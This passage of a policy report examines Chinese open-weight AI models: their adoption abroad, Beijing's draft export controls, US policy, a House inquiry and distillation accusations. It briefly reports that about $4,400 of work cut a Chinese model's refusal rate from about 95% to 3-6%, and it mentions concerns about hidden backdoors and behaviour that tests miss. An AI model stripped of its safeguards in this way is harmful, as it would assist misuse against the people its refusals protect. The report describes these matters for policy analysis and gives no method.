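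The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) argues that open models let factories, logistics networks and robot makers adopt AI cheaply, and that the real-world data they generate by using it could give China advantages that American closed models can't easily match. This plausibly explains how open models might strengthen Chinese industry, but it applies less to influence over users elsewhere, because a foreign manufacturer that runs Qwen on its own servers doesn't have to send Alibaba any data.

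Open models can also help Chinese companies sell cloud services and hardware. Cases in Singapore and Africa show how much the resulting ties can differ.

Singapore's national AI programme chose Qwen3 in 2025 as the base for its flagship language model. Alibaba says Qwen3 supports 119 languages, which is useful in a multilingual region, and its Apache licence lets the programme modify it freely. Meinhardt and colleagues suggest that such government adoption may bring customers from across Southeast Asia to Alibaba's cloud business.

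That is a forecast, and the licence doesn't require it. The programme can run its model on any suitable servers, and it would keep the weights if Alibaba changed its policy. It could move to another base model without Alibaba's permission, though it would have to spend time and money repeating much of the training. Singapore therefore relies on Alibaba mainly for future improvements. The choice is a commercial success for Qwen, but it isn't evidence that Singapore has moved closer to Beijing on foreign policy or AI rules.

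Huawei, a Chinese telecoms and cloud company, has marketed DeepSeek models as part of its cloud service in South Africa and other parts of sub-Saharan Africa. Huawei and its competitor ZTE have long supplied networks and data centres in developing countries. Customers get a working service without buying powerful servers, but Huawei controls the machines, the price and continued access. Meinhardt and colleagues warn that customers of Chinese cloud providers may expose their data to the Chinese government.

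The customer depends mainly on Huawei. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, so Huawei can sell access to it without paying DeepSeek. The licence also lets other cloud companies host the same weights, so the customer can leave Huawei and keep using the model, which a closed model would not allow. Leaving will be harder for a customer that also relies on Huawei for network equipment, data storage and technical support. The African case supports the dependence argument better than Singapore's does, but most of that dependence comes from the hosting and hardware.

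Neither case shows political influence, since neither gives any sign that a government changed a vote, a regulation or a purchasing decision because it relied on Chinese AI. In the United States, where companies have widely adopted Chinese models, Congress has instead responded with an investigation.

### What a supplier can take away

The House committees compare Chinese models to the cheap Huawei and ZTE network equipment that spread through the United States before Congress funded a $5 billion programme to replace it. They argue that the models will be harder to remove because renamed derivatives are hard to trace and replacing them can take months of work.

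Hidden origins are a problem for anyone who wants to know what software they are running, but they don't give a supplier much leverage. Downloaded weights work without any contact with the developer, and the rights granted under the Apache licence are, by its terms, perpetual and irrevocable. Spending months replacing a model is a serious burden, but users can choose when to do it and keep the old model running in the meantime.

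Hosted services are much easier to withdraw than downloaded models, as Anthropic's customers found in June. A developer can also keep later versions to itself. Alibaba did not publish Qwen4-Max, so anyone who wants the company's best model now has to use it as a service, though every earlier Qwen model still works. At the current pace of improvement, a fixed copy can fall well behind within a year, which matters a great deal for writing software but very little for sorting invoices.

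Licence terms can change with each release. The House committees report that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and they take this as a sign that developers have begun to make money from earlier adoption. Alibaba had already set similar conditions for the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, and Moonshot asked for attribution from products using Kimi K2, released in July 2025, if they had more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue. The newer terms could be expensive for a big company that wants to upgrade, but they don't alter the rights of people who downloaded earlier models under looser licences.

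Competition among Chinese developers offers further protection. More than a dozen Chinese organisations publish powerful models, so a company that dislikes Alibaba's terms can try DeepSeek, Moonshot or Z.ai. But these developers all answer to the same government, and the company would have far fewer alternatives if Beijing restricted all of them at once. The dependence argument is strongest in that case.

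### Beijing's own restrictions

Nine days before the opening of the Shanghai conference where Xi praised openness, Reuters reported that commerce ministry officials had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models. The talks covered both open and closed models, including some the companies had not yet released. Two of the sources said the limits might apply only to future models, according to the version of the report in The Straits Times.

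Chinese officials worried that Washington might use Mythos to exploit weaknesses in Chinese software, and China had already taken several steps to keep its own AI at home. In May, Chinese legal experts had proposed tiered rules for open-source AI. Developers of basic tools would only need to file some information, more advanced technology would need a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay unpublished or inside China.

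OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips*, another account of the July talks, reports that officials considered limiting foreign downloads of weights while still letting overseas customers use the models as services. This would have let Beijing cut off foreign users, which it can't do once they have downloaded the weights. The idea fits the House committees' theory better than anything else reported about Chinese policy, although the officials said they wanted to stop the West from acquiring Chinese technology and start-ups.

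Industry participants warned regulators that tighter controls could slow innovation and limit adoption abroad, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology*. A policy brief from the Washington think tank FDD (2026) describes the Chinese government as torn between spreading open models worldwide and containing the dangers of more advanced ones.

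The formal proposal was much gentler on open release than the July reports had suggested. On 16 October the commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to China's list of banned and restricted exports (商务部 [Ministry of Commerce], 2026). The draft would ban exports of AI systems that generate and mutate malicious code, and restrict exports of tools that help find software vulnerabilities. Developers who release restricted AI technology as open source would get an automatic licence, which the commerce ministry's spokesperson said would normally be approved on filing. Technology already public through open-source release or academic papers would be exempt.

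The draft would also treat installing a restricted model on servers abroad as an export, with easier treatment for a company's own overseas cloud, but would exempt selling access through an app, a website or a programming interface. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) notes that this could let DeepSeek and Alibaba keep expanding internationally while giving Beijing more oversight of sensitive transfers. Members of WAICO would get additional help with technology exports, so the new organisation would offer a practical benefit as well as statements about equal access.

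The ministry says the rules don't target any particular country and follow international practice, since other major economies also control such exports. The United States could make a similar argument for its own export controls.

Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, gave more detail. Stan reports that it listed the draft's thresholds for large models as more than 10²⁶ training operations, more than 2 trillion parameters, or a place among the ten most capable in the world. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and Alibaba's Qwen4-Max exceed the parameter threshold, while most Qwen models are far below it. Models trained on what China classes as "important data" would face restrictions at any size, and exporting those trained on "core data" would be illegal.

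The account also announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax, a Shanghai developer, had registered and received "open-source and overseas licensing rights". Neither company immediately commented. If the post is accurate, DeepSeek can continue to publish its models, but now with the state's permission. Since 16 October, exporters of the listed technologies have had to register and state the recipient, destination and intended use on the form. It is hard to see how a developer could provide those details for a file that anyone can download.

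Public consultation ended on 15 November, and the ministries do not appear to have published a final list by early December. Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max as a closed model the day after the consultation ended, but it had kept earlier Max models closed too, so the launch is weak evidence that the draft rules influenced it. The interim registration rule remains in force until the final list takes effect. If the ministries adopt the draft unchanged, the most capable Chinese models will stay available to foreign developers under a licence that Beijing can stop granting automatically whenever it chooses.

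## How has the United States responded?

Before DeepSeek released R1, American officials mainly asked whether open weights were too dangerous to allow. In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, found too little evidence to justify restricting open-weight models. In its report, which President Biden had ordered, the agency recommended that the government keep monitoring the models so that it could act if the risks grew.

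R1 turned attention to competition. On 27 January 2025, as American technology shares fell, President Trump called its release a "wake-up call" for American industry. He also welcomed it because cheaper ways of building AI could help American companies too.

The administration set out a policy on open models that July in *America's AI Action Plan*. The plan says they have "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards in business and research. It leaves developers to decide whether to publish their weights and calls on the government to make publishing easier, mostly by giving start-ups and academics better access to computing power. It also directs NTIA, which had considered restrictions a year earlier, to help small businesses adopt open models. The plan sets no budget for training an American open model.

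On 5 August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. The larger model fits on a single data-centre chip and the smaller one on a good laptop. To test the risk of misuse before the release, OpenAI trained the larger model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and concluded that it still fell short of the company's threshold for high risk.

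### The case for American open models

The day before OpenAI's release, Nathan Lambert, who later co-wrote the ATOM Report on downloads, launched the ATOM Project (American Truly Open Models). Its founding essay, Interconnects' *Towards American Truly Open Models*, argues mainly that scientists outside the big companies need models whose inner workings they can study. By 2025, much of the research on reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, a popular training method, used Qwen. Lambert argues that closed laboratories do excellent work but concentrate on their next product and can pursue only some of the ideas worth trying.

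He also gives commercial and security reasons. Open models let American businesses build products without sending their data to a few large providers, and some companies already avoided Chinese models for fear of hidden backdoors, insecure code or censorship. The strongest argument is about research. Qwen's weights are free to study, but Alibaba has not published the training data, so researchers can't easily tell whether a new method taught the model something or brought out what it had already memorised. "Truly open" models would come with their data and code. OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss without the data, so it only partly meets this standard.

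The essay's main recommendation is at least one American laboratory with more than 10,000 leading chips, devoted to open models. It later calls for several clusters of that size, so that the laboratories can learn from each other and the effort doesn't depend on a single one. It advises against dividing the chips among many small projects, and says that shared academic computing, which the Action Plan relies on heavily, can't produce leading models by itself. Lambert wanted results within six to twelve months.

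### What American developers have released

Newer American entrants had about 56 million downloads by March 2026, compared with 942 million for Qwen. That 56 million can't include OpenAI, because Lambert and Brand find that gpt-oss had more downloads than all of Mistral's models combined, which had well over 100 million. Even with OpenAI added, the American newcomers were far behind Qwen.

American open models look much better against models of similar size. On Lambert and Brand's adoption metric, gpt-oss-120b reached about 20 times the cutoff for its class, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super scored nearly as high. A high score depends partly on having few popular rivals in the same class, and neither model competes with the small Qwen models that dominate the totals. But the scores show that developers will quickly adopt a good American open model when one exists.

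The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit in Seattle, comes closest to what the ATOM Project asked for, since it publishes the data and code for its Olmo models as well as the weights. In August 2025 the National Science Foundation and Nvidia promised it $152 million to develop open models for science. Olmo 3, released that November, had at most 32 billion parameters, so it is more useful for research than for competing with DeepSeek's largest models.

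More than a year after Lambert's appeal, American developers had not regained the lead. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the House committees cite an independent ranking in which the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese models. In December 2026, Raschka rated Amazon's Ergo the best American open-weight model and put it about six months behind the leading closed models, twice as far behind as Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

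Proposals for closing the gap differ mainly in what the government would have to do. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, wants safer American open models to become a national priority. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes a legal safe harbor, which protects those who meet set conditions from liability. In September 2026 Congress advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). None of these measures would by itself supply the large clusters of chips that Lambert considers essential.

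### The House investigation

On 20 November 2026, two House committees published the findings of their seven-month inquiry into Chinese models. Their Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino of Homeland Security and John Moolenaar of the select committee on China, had opened it in April with letters to Airbnb and to Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They added the delivery company DoorDash to the inquiry in July. All three companies supplied documents and briefed the committees' staff.

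Airbnb runs adapted Qwen models on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, drew the committees' attention by saying in October 2025 that the company was "relying a lot" on Qwen, according to the Washington Examiner's *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models* (2026).

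Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in Cursor, on a base model from Moonshot. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified it. DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families, counting only those that cost at least $5,000 each to run. That is a low threshold for a large company, so the count is better evidence of variety than of heavy dependence.

The committees reached five main findings:

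1. American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely, but much of that use is hard to trace.
2. Low cost, easy customisation and strong performance drive adoption, and the United States has no open-weight alternative that matches the combination.
3. Much of the apparent Chinese progress rests on abilities taken from American models, and American firms also sell training data to Chinese developers.
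4. Beijing uses open release deliberately to make other countries dependent, and developers have begun to charge for what they built up.
5. The risks are growing as the models become more capable, and ordinary tests may miss some of their behaviour.

The second finding has the best support. It matches what the companies did, and the chairmen had already conceded in their July letter to DoorDash, quoted in the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (2026), that companies may choose Chinese models for their abilities, price and flexibility. The first finding is plausible but harder to measure. The committees cite a 41% Chinese share of downloads, but that figure covers users worldwide, so it doesn't show how many American businesses rely on the models.

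For the fifth, the committees cite an estimate that $4,400 of work cut the refusal rate of Zhipu's newest model from about 95% to between 3% and 6%. They also found that a Chinese military tender for a cyber training facility required DeepSeek. The tender shows that the Chinese military finds DeepSeek useful, but it is not direct evidence about whether a copy running in an American data centre is safe.

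Bot Mutiny reviewed about 20 of the document's 50 pages and found no allegation in them that the three companies broke the law. Airbnb and DoorDash told the committees that they had never paid a Chinese developer. The committees accept that running the models on American servers greatly reduces the risk of sending user data to China.

Their 12 recommendations begin with an American open-weight initiative. They also include a standard for recording where models come from and an "AI bill of materials" that lists the models inside a product. They would bar Chinese-developed models from federal systems, federal contract work and high-risk functions in critical infrastructure, with a narrow waiver process. Other proposals cover sharing threat information, penalties for taking abilities from American models, and cooperation with allies.

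### The distillation accusations

The third finding is a different kind of objection to Chinese models, because a company could run Qwen safely on its own servers and still, on this view, be profiting from theft. In their April letter to Airbnb, the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) wrote that Chinese laboratories take abilities from American models by distillation and then give them away as open weights. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has publicly asked whether Chinese developers are "using stolen materials", according to CNA's *Chinese AI models at the centre of growing divide in Silicon Valley* (2026).

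Distillation is common and often legitimate, as when DeepSeek trained Qwen models on R1's answers. Critics accuse Chinese developers of using false accounts and intermediaries to collect answers from closed models whose terms forbid it. Most of the detailed accusations come from Anthropic and American security agencies.

| Date in 2026 | Accuser | Developers accused | Main claim |
|---|---|---|---|
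| February | Anthropic | DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax | Over 24,000 false accounts and 16 million exchanges with Claude |
| June | Anthropic | Alibaba | About 25,000 false accounts and 28.8 million exchanges |
| 8 September | NSA, CISA and FBI | DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, MiniMax, StepFun, Z.ai | Billions of tokens taken from several American models since at least late 2024 |
| 10 September | Anthropic | Seven laboratories, including Alibaba and DeepSeek | 151 million exchanges in one Alibaba campaign |

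The February figures appear in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). *Alibaba Faces Allegations of Stealing AI Capabilities from Anthropic* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) describes the June accusation, which Anthropic made in a letter to the Senate Banking Committee. The 151 million figure comes from *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (ClawBeat, 2026), which summarizes Anthropic's September report. It isn't clear whether that figure includes the exchanges counted in June.

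Anthropic's evidence against Alibaba is the more specific. In its June letter, Anthropic attributes traffic between 22 April and 5 June to operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen laboratory. The traffic averaged only about 26 exchanges per account per day, which a single programmer could easily produce, so the case depends on how Anthropic connected the accounts to each other and to Alibaba. Outsiders can't check this without Anthropic's records. Anthropic competes with Alibaba, but it is in the best position to see misuse of its own service, and the security agencies separately accuse Alibaba of distilling Claude and GPT-5 in late 2025 to improve Qwen's coding and customer-service skills.

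Even if the counts are all accurate, they measure only how much Alibaba took, which doesn't establish how much Qwen gained from it. The specific campaigns Alibaba is accused of came after Qwen had passed Llama in downloads, so they can't explain how it took the lead, though they might help explain why its newer models are good.

The accusation against DeepSeek is older, but the public evidence for it is weaker. The main official statement is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a joint advisory from the National Security Agency, the government's cybersecurity agency (CISA) and the FBI. It alleges that DeepSeek distilled 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. It also calls DeepSeek's famous $5.6 million training cost misleading because it leaves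 out the cost of the data.

The list of 12 models doesn't fit those dates. It includes GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September. Only the older GPT-4 models on it existed when DeepSeek first released V3 and R1. The agencies may have meant later updates of the two models, or may have merged several campaigns, but the list as written can't support the claim about the original V3 and R1. The charge against Moonshot has a similar problem, because its alleged sources include gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI had published for anyone to download and use.

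In February, Anthropic attributed about 150,000 of the 16 million exchanges, or roughly 1%, to DeepSeek, which suggests that the company used Claude comparatively little. This doesn't clear DeepSeek, because a small set of well-chosen answers can still help in training. DeepSeek gave a partial reply in its September 2025 *Nature* article on R1. It denied deliberately training on OpenAI's outputs but acknowledged that the web pages used to train V3's base model contained many answers written by OpenAI's models.

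Alibaba did not respond when the *Global Times* asked about the June letter. China's commerce ministry said the American government's charge had no basis in fact or law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026). Tian Feng, a former research head at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, told Chen and Zhang that distillation is standard practice and that Anthropic wants to protect a monopoly. His first point is not in dispute, since the advisory also accepts distillation as a legitimate technique.

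A better objection, from a commentary on the Chinese site Huxiu, is that Anthropic uses "distillation attack" for three different things: breaking a contract, creating false accounts, and passing users' requests to Claude without telling them. Secretly passing on requests mostly wrongs the Chinese developers' own customers, and the breach of contract may be only a commercial dispute. The commentary also criticises Chinese founders for failing to foresee that such a dispute could become a national-security case.

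American specialists disagree about how much of Chinese AI progress distillation explains. In testimony to the select committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan described it as one of several ways Chinese laboratories cope with a shortage of computing power. Yusuf Mahmood told the same hearing that Chinese successes are increasingly part of an illicit, state-backed campaign. The advisory makes the strongest claim, calling distillation the core of the companies' development strategy, but the public evidence doesn't show how much it contributed compared with the companies' own engineering. DeepSeek's published methods and Qwen's many small models are hard to explain by copied answers alone.

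The advisory recommends that American AI companies detect suspicious patterns, share information, and subtly worsen the answers they give to suspected distillers. These measures could slow future copying, but customers who were wrongly suspected would get worse answers without being told. The measures wouldn't affect weights that Alibaba and DeepSeek have already published.

### Existing limits and the case for more

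Most limits in force apply to governments. Texas, New York and Virginia banned DeepSeek from state devices in early 2025. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to keep AI from DeepSeek and some other Chinese companies off its systems, and restricts the use of that AI by Pentagon contractors. The Commerce Department has also put Zhipu on its Entity List, which limits what Americans can export to the company but doesn't stop them from downloading its models.

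A broader bill, the No Adversarial AI Act of June 2025, would bar federal agencies from buying or using Chinese AI. It would make exceptions for research and counterterrorism, according to SecurityWeek's *Bipartisan Bill Aims to Block Chinese AI From Federal Agencies*. The chairmen called for a similar ban 17 months later, which implies that Washington still had no general ban.

Private companies can still use Qwen and DeepSeek, and American opinion is divided over whether they should. Users such as Airbnb get a cheap model that they can adapt and keep on servers they control. In *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), Mark Montgomery of the Washington think tank FDD argues that businesses will always neglect security for a lower initial cost. His criticism fits some companies better than others. Airbnb chose American servers, which is itself a security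 measure. Cursor's customers couldn't weigh the risk of using a model built on one from Moonshot, because they didn't know that it was.

Cursor's case also shows that a ban would be difficult to enforce, because renaming a derivative can hide its origin. A bill of materials would help with honest suppliers. Federal contracts could give dishonest ones a reason to comply, because a company that makes a false declaration to the government risks losing its contract and being sued. The proposed bar on use in federal contract work is therefore more practical than a ban on all business use. A rule against paying Chinese developers would achieve even less, since it wouldn't have affected Airbnb or DoorDash.

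DoorDash told the committees that replacing one model, embedded in a larger system, could take up to six months, but that it could replace most of the others almost immediately. This weakens the comparison with Huawei equipment, which engineers had to remove from physical sites. If most companies are in DoorDash's position, waiting a year or two for a better American model would harm them much less than the chairmen fear. Companies that have built a whole product on a Chinese model, as Anysphere did, would have more to lose.

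Restricting the models first would have uneven effects. A company could probably summarise support calls with gpt-oss or Nemotron after some new training and testing, because the task doesn't require the best model. A start-up that needs the strongest downloadable coding model would have to accept a weaker American one or pay for a closed service. Experts quoted in Global Times' *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash on use of Chinese AI* (2026) warn that restrictions would raise costs for American companies and consumers. The newspaper has an obvious interest in saying so, but the House committees' own second finding supports their warning.

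A ban could create demand for American open models, and the federal government is a large enough customer to make that demand worth meeting. But a ban can't supply the chips or persuade a company to publish its best work, and developers in Singapore or South Korea could keep using Qwen. The Chinese government may also restrict the strongest models before the United States does. Fedasiuk (2026), in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, expects China's most powerful models to stop being freely downloadable. American companies would then need a replacement for future versions even if Congress never passed a ban.
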